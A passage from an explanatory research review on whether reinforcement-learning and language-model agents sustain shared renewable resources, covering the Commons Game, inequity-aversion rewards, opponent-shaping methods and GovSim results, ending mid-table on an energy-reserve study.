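Agents with a higher δ, which gave more weight to future rewards, also fired more, because time spent aiming brings a reward only later. Agents with larger neural networks fired more too, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves got more reward for catching their prey together, and there larger networks led to more cooperation. Larger networks seem to have helped the agents learn whichever policy was harder.

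### The Commons Game

In Perolat and colleagues' Commons Game, learning agents harvest a stock of apples that they can destroy. Apples regrow faster when other apples are near, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, but the target can't harvest while it is removed, and the attacker spends time aiming.

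Individual rewards turned out to be a poor guide to what a group of agents was doing, so the researchers defined four measures. For *N* agents and an episode of *T* steps, let *R*ᵢ be the number of apples that agent *i* collects. The measures, averaged over episodes, are:

Efficiency: *U* = Σᵢ*R*ᵢ / *T*

Equality: *E* = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ*R*ᵢ)

Sustainability: *S* = Σᵢ*t*ᵢ / *N*, where *t*ᵢ is the average step at which agent *i* collects its apples

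Peace: *P* = (*NT* − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / *T*

Efficiency is the group's harvest per step, and peace is the average number of agents in play. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so two agents with 9 apples and 1 apple score 0.6. Sustainability is the average step at which agents eat, so it doesn't measure how much stock they leave behind. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a steady harvest scores about 500, while a group that strips everything in the first 200 steps scores below 200.

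In the first of three training phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents wandered about and ate the apples they came across. This phase lasted about 900 episodes. Apples stayed plentiful, and the agents soon stopped using the beam because it gained them nothing. They then became good at harvesting, and in the second phase, called tragedy, they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

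From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually to slightly above their original level, while peace declined. Perolat and colleagues call this phase maturity. The agents had learned to hit a rival with the beam when apples were scarce and eat what it would have eaten. Later they did so even when apples were less scarce. With more agents in time-out at any moment, fewer were harvesting, and the stock survived. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. The recovery was therefore due in large part to fighting, and there is little sign that the agents learned to hold back for the group's sake.

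The recovery also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the three phases with DQN agents, then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more widely used method that adjusts the policy directly and learns only from recent experience. The PPO agents fell into the tragedy and never recovered under any of the settings or training lengths tested. The researchers suggest that once every agent is greedy, PPO agents have only greedy behaviour to learn from, whereas DQN agents also learn from older, stored experience.

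### Exclusion and inequality

The single-agent experiments showed that a lone owner has good reason to conserve. To test whether an agent would make itself an owner, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. It learned to patrol a small territory and drive the others out, and it kept a healthy stock of apples inside. The other eleven generally depleted the apples on the rest of the map. The agent with the beam collected more apples than they did while ranging over less ground.

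The researchers then armed every agent and added walls that divided the map into regions. Where a region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one map, where some regions had more apples than others, the other agents never caught up. Outcomes were more equal on maps with more entrances or no inner walls. Exclusion thus preserved part of the resource but shut most agents out of it.

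The agents fought more than was best for the group. Late in training, an agent always did better with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, whatever the others had chosen. Self-interest therefore led every agent to fire, although the group's total harvest was highest when seven agents did not.

### Envy and guilt

One way to change what agents learn is to change what rewards them. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model of inequity aversion that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people. Each agent's payoff *r*ᵢ becomes

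*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − [α/(*N* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − [β/(*N* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0).

The α term, often called envy, lowers an agent's payoff when others have more than it does. The β term, called guilt, lowers it when the agent has more than others. Hughes and colleagues got the best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five agents takes 20 units while the others take 10 each, guilt reduces its payoff only to 19.5, but envy reduces each of the others' payoffs from 10 to −2.5.

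In a game that lasts many steps, agents eat at different moments, and a comparison of single steps would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards, which each agent could observe for every player. The smoothed reward is

*e*ᵢ,ₜ = δλ*e*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *r*ᵢ,ₜ,

where λ controls how fast past rewards fade. Smoothing also makes the small guilt coefficient matter more. If δλ were 0.95, for example, one apple would add a total of 20 to an agent's smoothed reward over time. An agent that stayed ahead of everyone else would then pay 0.05 × 20 = 1 in guilt for that apple, which cancels its value.

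Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Harvest and in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. The beam in these games fines its target 50 points and takes 1 point from the agent that uses it. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning, but it helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but a single envious agent was enough to make a group in Harvest sustainable, because it fined the agents that overharvested.

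The extra terms seem to help by shortening the delay between overuse and its cost. When the researchers delivered the envy or guilt signal late, the benefit disappeared. Both repairs have serious drawbacks, however. Envious agents preserved the apples but wasted a large part of the gain on fines, and guilty agents were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it. (Punishment can also support norms that agents learn from one another, a separate subject.)

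### Learning that takes account of other learners

Other methods change how an agent learns rather than changing its rewards. An independent learner adjusts its policy as though the other agents' policies were fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed an agent that accounts for how its own behaviour affects what the other agent learns. The method, LOLA, began a line of research called opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may be a partner.

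Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two agents' policies, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ denote the gradient with respect to each, which is the direction of steepest increase. A naive learner changes its policy by η∇₁*V*₁, where η is a step size. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the other agent has taken one naive learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂*V*₂. To a first approximation, and with equal step sizes, its own change is then

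Δθ₁ = η∇₁*V*₁ + η²(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

In the new term, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how agent 1's reward depends on agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. Together they favour behaviour that teaches agent 2 to act in ways that benefit agent 1.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents learned something like tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, even though each was maximising only its own reward. In its basic form, LOLA needs the other agent's parameters and assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this assumption "arrogant", because two LOLA agents each expect to shape the other without being shaped. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), later methods either refine LOLA's calculation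 or use meta-learning, in which an outer learner finds out over many episodes how its actions influence the way others learn.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a much simpler formula. An action's advantage, *A*, is how much more total reward it brings than the agent would expect on average in that situation. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step *t* with

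*A**₁,ₜ = *A*₁,ₜ + *w*δ(Σₖ δᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*₁,ₖ)*A*₂,ₜ,

where the sum runs over earlier steps *k* < *t* and *w* is a weight that the designer chooses. If the interaction has gone well for agent 1 so far, the sum is positive, and the agent becomes more likely to do things that help agent 2. If it has gone badly, the sign flips.

Suppose an action loses agent 1 half a point and gains agent 2 one point, and *w*δ is 0.2. After a good history, with a sum of 4, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so agent 1 learns to take the action. After a bad history, with a sum of −4, it is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, so agent 1 learns not to. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which adds one such term for each of the others.

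Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA implicitly performs the same kind of calculation. They also proved that the extra term vanishes when the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. This makes the method stable, but it also means that the term cannot move agents out of an equilibrium of mutual defection, so it can help only earlier, while they are still learning.

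### Results on Commons Harvest

Melting Pot, a suite of test games from DeepMind, includes Commons Harvest, a group of successors to the Commons Game. In the Open version, anyone can reach any apple. In Closed, the apples lie in two rooms with one entrance each, and in Partnership each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents. Melting Pot tests trained agents alongside agents they didn't encounter in training, which shows whether they keep cooperating when others don't.

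Duque and colleagues placed five copies of their Advantage Alignment agent in Commons Harvest Open with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained for a billion steps to exploit others scores 1, their agents averaged 1.63. No other method in the comparison averaged more than 0.94. In recordings, the Advantage Alignment agents kept more of the apple bushes alive for longer. The 1.63 average comes from the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how the method usually performs.

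In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several Melting Pot games to run at least 50 times faster. They also tested a simpler fix on all three Harvest maps, in which PPO agents exchanged part of their rewards. In the table, a ratio of 0.5 means that an agent gets half as much reward when another agent eats an apple as when it eats one itself.

| Map | Own reward only | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
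|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

Incentives can explain the sharp rise on the Open map. In the earlier example of five agents and a stock that doubles, an agent that takes one extra unit gains a net 0.6, while the other four lose 1.6 in total. Taking the unit stops being worthwhile once the agent weighs the others' losses at more than 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, of its own. The apples grow by different rules, so the threshold may differ, but there should be one, and returns on the Open map jump between ratios of 0.25 and 0.5.

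Agents trained only on their own rewards did hardly better in Closed than in Open, although Closed has doorways that an agent could guard. Perolat and colleagues' finding about exclusion evidently doesn't hold for every learner. One possible reason is that many of the SocialJax runs used a single policy network for all agents, which would make it hard for any one agent to specialise as a guard.

Too much generosity can also waste a resource. Guo and colleagues rewarded agents on the Open map for favouring others as strongly as possible. These agents left more apples uneaten than agents with a common reward did, and earned a return of only about 255.

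Sharing rewards also leaves a group vulnerable to selfish outsiders. On the Open map, a single selfish agent among cooperators did severe damage, mostly by eating the last apple in a patch. Duque and colleagues saw a similar weakness in a negotiation game, where agents trained on summed rewards did well together but kept cooperating with selfish agents that exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation.

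Lee, Wang and colleagues published the newest shaping method, DUOS, in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026). They trained a network to produce the learning rule instead of deriving it by hand. The trained rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and observations during play, not the other agent's parameters or rewards. It ranked first on average in a tournament of five two-player games.

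In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and in almost all of them by the end. The same method can evidently also be used to exploit another agent's cooperation. When DUOS played against a naive learner, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds by the end and DUOS in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues made DUOS play its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS had obtained the learner's cooperation by changing its own behaviour over time.

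Lee and colleagues have not yet tested DUOS on a shared stock and leave Harvest to future work. In the Coin Game, the only one of their five games played on a grid, the rule they discovered amounted to ordinary independent learning and came third of five. They also left Advantage Alignment out of the tournament because their version failed their reproduction checks. Those checks were for simpler games, so the failure does not refute the Commons Harvest result, but that result would be more convincing if another group repeated it.

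Researchers are now applying the same ideas to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains them with Advantage Alignment. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), every team of language-model agents eventually exhausted the shared resource in a version of Commons Harvest with hidden rules.

### Do altered rewards assume the cooperation they produce?

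It is unsurprising that agents cooperate when researchers reward them for one another's success. Hughes and colleagues object to training agents on the group's total reward for this reason, since in their view it assumes away the question of how altruism arises. Foerster and colleagues similarly criticise earlier methods in which designers wrote reciprocity directly into the algorithm.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who controls all the agents can build cooperation in, and needs to know only whether it works and whether it withstands outsiders. Caftory and colleagues openly take this approach. They score whole episodes by a chosen measure, such as efficiency or equality, and train a model to assign rewards to single actions so that better episodes receive higher total rewards. PPO agents trained on these rewards avoided the tragedy of the commons. One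 version of the model learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple, although the researchers had not specified that such apples matter.

A common reward explains very little about how cooperation arises. Inequity aversion explains more, because its formula contains no preference for restraint. If five agents strip the orchard at the same rate, the envy and guilt terms are both zero, and the formula gives the agents no reason to stop. Neither term worked in every game, though one would expect each to do so if it simply wrote cooperation into the agents. Sustainable harvesting in Harvest came from fines that the agents learned to impose. Even so, the researchers provided the beam, made the fined agent lose 50 times as much reward as the agent imposing the fine, and chose α and β because they worked. They leave open whether such preferences could evolve without a designer.

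Opponent shaping answers the objection most directly, since each agent still maximises its own reward, but it makes assumptions about what information is available. LOLA needs the other agent's policy and learning rule, or estimates of them. Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of what is good for the other agent, which in training requires access to that agent's rewards. DUOS needs neither once it is deployed, but its designers trained it against a chosen mix of opponents, 40% of them copies of itself. When it played a copy of itself in training, they gave both copies the average of their two payoffs.

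## Do groups of language-model agents keep a renewable resource alive?

Reinforcement-learning agents learn the effects of overharvesting only by doing it repeatedly, whereas a language model can read the growth rule in its instructions and talk to the other users. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, to test whether groups of language-model agents can sustain a shared resource. Several later studies reuse or adapt it.

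### The rules of GovSim

Five agents, each running on a copy of the same model, share a stock of 100 units for up to 12 months. In the fishery scenario, the units are tons of fish in a lake. Each month, every agent first decides privately how much to catch, and all five catches happen at once. The simulation then reveals what each agent took, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, up to a cap of 100 tons, as in the earlier five-agent example. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything more. The first discussion comes after the first harvest, so agents that strip the lake in month one never get to agree on a limit.

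In the pasture scenario, the agents are shepherds who decide how many sheep to put on 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, the agents own factories on a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water. Grass and clean water double just as fish do, so the three scenarios are the same game in different words. Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid nudging agents towards greed or cooperation.

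GovSim's sustainability threshold is the most that the agents together can take without shrinking the stock from one round to the next. For a full lake, the threshold is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. When the lake holds 80 tons, the threshold is 40, which keeps the stock at 80 but does not let it recover.

Six measures describe a run. The last column gives their values if all five agents take 20 tons in the first month and empty the lake.

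| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months the stock lasts, up to 12 | 1 |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all 12 months | 0% |
| Total gain | Units that one agent collects | 20 |
| Efficiency | Group's total catch as a share of 600, the yield of taking 50 every month | 16.7% |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' gains | 100% |
| Overuse | Share of individual catches above the threshold | 0% or 100% |

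The last entry is ambiguous because the published formula compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. By that formula, an agent overuses a full lake only if it takes more than 50 tons alone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) dropped the measure for this reason and counted the rounds in which the group as a whole took too much. But when *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran GovSim, a group in which every agent took exactly 20 tons scored 100% for overuse. That score makes sense only if the software compares each catch with an equal share of the threshold. Overuse figures from different GovSim studies may therefore not be comparable.

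### Results with the models of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. The table covers 13 of the models they tested.

| Model | Runs survived, of 15 | Average survival (months) | Average gain per agent (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
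| Eight others | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Most of the failing groups emptied the stock in the first month. Even GPT-4o's agents collected little more than half of what the resource could have supplied. The models did better in the fishery than in the other scenarios. Piatti and colleagues suggest this may be because the fishery has only one quantity to track, whereas a shepherd has to relate sheep to grass.

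Overuse rose by 22% when the researchers removed the discussion for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs. When agents could talk, they usually agreed on limits at or below the threshold, and they held each other to a limit mostly by proposing numbers. GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of their remarks as negotiation, 45% as information and only 1% as excuses or punishment. A human annotator agreed with its more detailed labels 72% of the time.

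Such agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit without concern for the others. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8. Average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8, and equality from 94.4% to 71.7%. In some runs, the others objected to the newcomer's large first-month catch and persuaded it to cut back.

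Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The idea goes back to Kant, and psychologists have found that people use it in social dilemmas. Piatti's team added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months and average gain by 29 units.

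The sentence invited moral reflection but also stated the sustainable figure. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) separated the two elements and found that most of the improvement came from the figure. Prompts with explicit figures consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones.

### Component skills and survival

To find out why models failed, Piatti and colleagues gave each one four sets of 150 short problems. They then fitted a straight line relating the models' accuracy to their average survival time. R² is the share of the variation in survival time that the line accounts for.

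| Skill | R² |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the stock changes | 0.69 |
| Choosing a sustainable catch without discussion | 0.92 |
| Calculating the threshold when told that all agents take equal amounts | 0.76 |
| Calculating the threshold when the model must guess what the others will take | 0.82 |

No model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time when it had to decide alone, which Piatti and colleagues take as further evidence that discussion matters. They conclude that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of greedy harvests. The correlations fit that explanation but do not establish it. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so scores on almost any test of ability would correlate somewhat with survival. Most of the models also lasted only about one month, so the slope of each line depends heavily on the few that lasted longer.

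### Reruns with newer models

Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. Agents using GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a newer model with downloadable weights, survived every run. GPT-4o's agents were needlessly cautious and gained 71 tons each, while GPT-4-turbo's gained 120. GPT-4o-mini's agents emptied the lake in the first month, but with the universalization sentence they lasted all 12 months and made the maximum gain.

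The original study found that only the largest models could sustain a resource. But Silverio et al. later found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model derived from a reasoning model, could too, so training evidently matters as well as size.

Rehm tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 in a version of the fishery where each agent needs 7 units per round. An agent that falls short and has no savings drops out for good. The results below come from five runs per model, with groups that could talk but not pass binding laws.

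| Model | Runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds | Runs in which it also lost no agent | Rounds in which the group took over 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 21% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 23% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

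Of the 40 groups, 29 lasted. Using a newer model doesn't guarantee that a group will last. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups collapsed after 2.6 rounds on average, while the much older GPT-4-turbo sustained the original fishery without trouble. But the two games differ, and the need to catch 7 units may have led some agents to take more.

Mistral Large 3's groups failed in the opposite way. They never took more than 50 units in a round, so at least 50 were always left, and the lake must have refilled to 100 each round. An average of 3.4 of the five agents still dropped out because they didn't get enough fish, although the lake could have supplied 50 units a round and the five together needed only 35. By GovSim's survival rate, these runs would count as complete successes.

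*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that in a related game, groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 agents all survived 12 rounds in every run when no agent had power over the rest. GPT-4o-mini collapsed immediately in GovSim, so its success in this game is probably due more to the rules than to the model. The total payoff is highest when no agent takes anything, which makes restraint much easier to choose.

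Groups that cannot talk still do poorly. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without discussion, using five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With an ordinary prompt that asked each agent to reason and then act, the fishery lasted an average of 5.6 months over 50 games. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that copies of three recent models, unable to communicate, preserved a shared energy reserve when it was plentiful and drained it when it was scarce. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so they show only how small and mid-sized models behave.

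### Kantian equilibrium

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same has a formal counterpart in economics. The economist John Roemer proposed it for games in which, in the simplest case, all players have the same options and payoffs. Let *r*(*a*) be what each player receives when all of them choose action *a*. As Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, define it, an action *a*\* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if

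*r*(*a*\*) ≥ *r*(*a*) for every available action *a*.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. A Kantian player compares only the outcomes in which both act alike, so it cooperates because 3 is more than 1.

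To make the same comparison for the fishery, suppose a ton next month is worth 0.9 of a ton today. If every agent takes 10 tons a month indefinitely, each agent's catch is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 tons today. If they each take 5 a month, it is worth 50, and if they each take 20, it is worth only 20, because the lake is then empty. The best rule for everyone is therefore to take 10 whenever the lake is full. This rule is not a Nash equilibrium if the others merely share the later loss, because the agent that took 20 while the other four took 10 in the earlier example came out 6 units ahead.

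Bharadwaj and colleagues based a learning algorithm, Kant-Q, on this idea. It is a form of Q-learning in which an agent updates its estimates only after steps where every agent chose the same action. The agent learns what happens when everyone takes 10 tons or everyone takes 20, but not what it could gain by acting differently from the others. In a simplified, language-free version of GovSim's fishery, Kant-Q agents in groups of 5 and of 200 each caught 10 tons every month. Ordinary independent Q-learners each asked for more than 45 tons and emptied the lake immediately.

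To achieve this result, Kant-Q agents had to share a random seed during training, so that they always tried the same action at the same time. When they explored independently, they rarely chose the same action, and groups of five lasted only 5.4 months. Kant-Q agents also have no defence against a defector, because they neither detect nor punish one. Kant-Q therefore shows what agents can achieve if they all reason this way, but it gives a self-interested agent no reason to do so.

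*Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests whether language models can follow such reasoning. It compares agents told to maximise their own payoff with agents given Kantian prompts, in a game about scarce shared computing resources. The models could reproduce Kantian behaviour, but results depended on how the prompt described the Kantian agent, and weaker models appeared to do better in some cases. This is a closer test of the principle than GovSim's universalization sentence, which supplied the answer that a Kantian agent is supposed to work out.

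When agents have unequal needs or abilities, it isn't enough for each to ask what happens if everyone takes 10. In Roemer's multiplicative version of this test, each agent considers changing its own action by a given proportion only if it would want everyone to change theirs by the same proportion. According to *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026), this approach no longer benefits every agent once inequality passes a threshold, and some agents would then prefer the Nash outcome.

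### What survival in the game shows

A group that survives 12 months has restrained its harvest, but this may be partly because of how the task was worded, and the group might not show the same restraint with another resource. Yuan and colleagues' agents kept the fishery going for 5.6 months on average, the pasture for 2.6 and the river for 1.4, although the arithmetic is the same in all three. Curvo and colleagues added a scenario in which housemates must spend effort removing trash before the house becomes unlivable. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet GPT-4o-mini and several other models whose fishery had collapsed within two months lasted all 12. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they had not done when fishing. The researchers suggest that the models may be averse to losses, or may have picked up habits of sharing chores from human writing. Translating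 the fishery instructions into Japanese made much less difference, so the scenario seems to matter more than the language it is written in.

GovSim's numbers also make the sustainable catch unusually easy to work out. It is half of 100 split among five agents, or 10 each, and a group that settles on 10 never has to calculate again because the lake is full at the start of every month. Under these conditions, a fixed habit can look like good management. GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record in Rehm's fishery seems to be an example. Its agents gained an average of 7 units per round, exactly what they needed to stay in the game, and left 30% of the sustainable yield uncaught.

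Rehm then let the lake's capacity shrink during the game, to 65 units in one version and 56 in another. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups collapsed in all five runs of each version, in round 8 when capacity fell to 65 and in round 7 when it fell to 56. A constant total catch of 35 would empty the lake in those same rounds if its capacity began to fall in round 3, so the agents evidently kept taking about 7 each as the resource declined. At a capacity of 65, the lake could barely have fed all five agents for 12 rounds, and only if they had caught more while it was full and saved the surplus.

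The training data of models trained since 2024 may also include GovSim, because Piatti and colleagues published its code and prompts. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "contamination" for a benchmark's presence in training data and "memorization" for reproducing the text instead of solving the problem. Exposure to a benchmark can inflate scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a public set of exam questions, and most did worse when the questions were reworded.

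Recall is unlikely to explain all of the GovSim results. All three scenarios became public together, and the pasture is Hardin's own famous example, yet Yuan and colleagues' agents managed it much worse than the fishery. A more direct test would change the growth rate or the number of agents so that a memorized answer of "10 tons each" would be wrong.

Finally, most of these groups consist of copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which reruns GovSim with GPT-4.1 and other models, explains the choice as a way to keep differences in ability from creating leaders or victims. Using copies also makes the group unusual, because if one agent concludes that restraint is best, the others probably will too, which is the assumption behind Kantian reasoning. Copies are just as likely to share mistakes. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery,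 all five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons in the first month of every run.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group, running each combination three times. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run. In one conversation, the GPT-4o-mini agent, which had taken 20 tons, agreed to go back to 10 after a DeepSeek agent pointed out the danger. Groups of three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents survived one run in three, and groups with fewer DeepSeek agents never survived. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents had survived every run, but groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months on average.

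## Is overuse caused by selfishness, miscalculation or failure to coordinate?

A group can exhaust a shared resource through selfishness, miscalculation or a failure to coordinate. As the earlier five-agent example showed, researchers can't tell which from the state of the stock alone. They have to change one condition and see whether the overuse stops.

| Cause | If agents learn the sustainable take | If agents can agree on shares | If restraint pays each agent |
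|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | Overuse continues | Overuse continues unless someone enforces the agreement | Overuse stops |
| Miscalculation | Overuse stops | Overuse stops only if some agent knows the right figure | Overuse continues |
| Failure to coordinate | Overuse continues if nobody knows who should take what | Overuse stops | Overuse continues |

### Agents that learn the sustainable take

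GovSim gives the clearest support for miscalculation as a cause of overuse. Silverio et al. found that GovSim's universalization sentence helped mostly because of the number it contained. That number would have been of little use to an agent set on taking more than its share.

Altruistic agents can also fail through poor judgement. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared groups of language-model agents that began with altruistic or selfish instructions. With larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the altruistic groups made their shared resource last longer. With smaller models, the selfish groups often lasted longer, and the altruistic ones sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

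An agent may also know the right answer and not act on it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a public goods game. Six agents start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds an agent can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, the agents keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*. When each agent contributes an equal share of 20, each keeps 20. When nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so contributing is better for the group only if *p* is above one half.

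The researchers ran 3,950 games with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All but Grok contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, although this only cost them money. In separate calls, the researchers asked the models which strategy would earn more. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed.

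Part of this apparent generosity came from a prompt that did not state the player's goal. With neutral wording and zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 18.0 units and Gemini paid 19.9. When the prompt added that only the agent's own cash mattered, they paid 0.3 and 1.4. Both models still paid about 20 at a risk of 10%, which makes sense only for an agent that strongly dislikes risk.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners to test whether it responded to others at all. Each model did respond, but crudely. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half the variation for an agent that always made the best reply. Qwen3-235B contributed more when its partners contributed nothing, and both it and Grok kept contributing after the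 outcome was settled.

Such habits can make a group fail even when there is no conflict over shares. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always missed the target by one round's contributions. Groups of only Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because an exact equal split leaves no margin for one missed contribution.

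### Self-interested agents and a shared energy reserve

A fixed habit may also explain much of the overuse in *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with four copies of one model acting as electricity users who also produce some of their own. Each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, but it can switch off 3 kWh of that demand. It can keep its surplus in a private battery or add it to a shared reserve. If each agent stores its whole surplus in its battery and switches nothing off, it still needs 2.75 kWh a night from the reserve, or 11 kWh for the group. The utility grid supplies any remaining demand at a high cost.

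Each agent received a prompt with instructions to protect its own supply and a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity. The prompt had no instructions to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents could see the reserve's level, but they could not communicate or see how much the others drew.

The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts half full. Ignoring wear, a reserve of *S* kWh gains *rS*(1 − *S*/60) kWh each day. This gain is highest, at 15*r* kWh, when the reserve is half full. The researchers kept demand fixed and varied only *r*. The last three columns below give the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve fell below half full, as a proportion of the half-full level, averaged over 24 rounds and ten runs.

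| Condition | Peak regrowth (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
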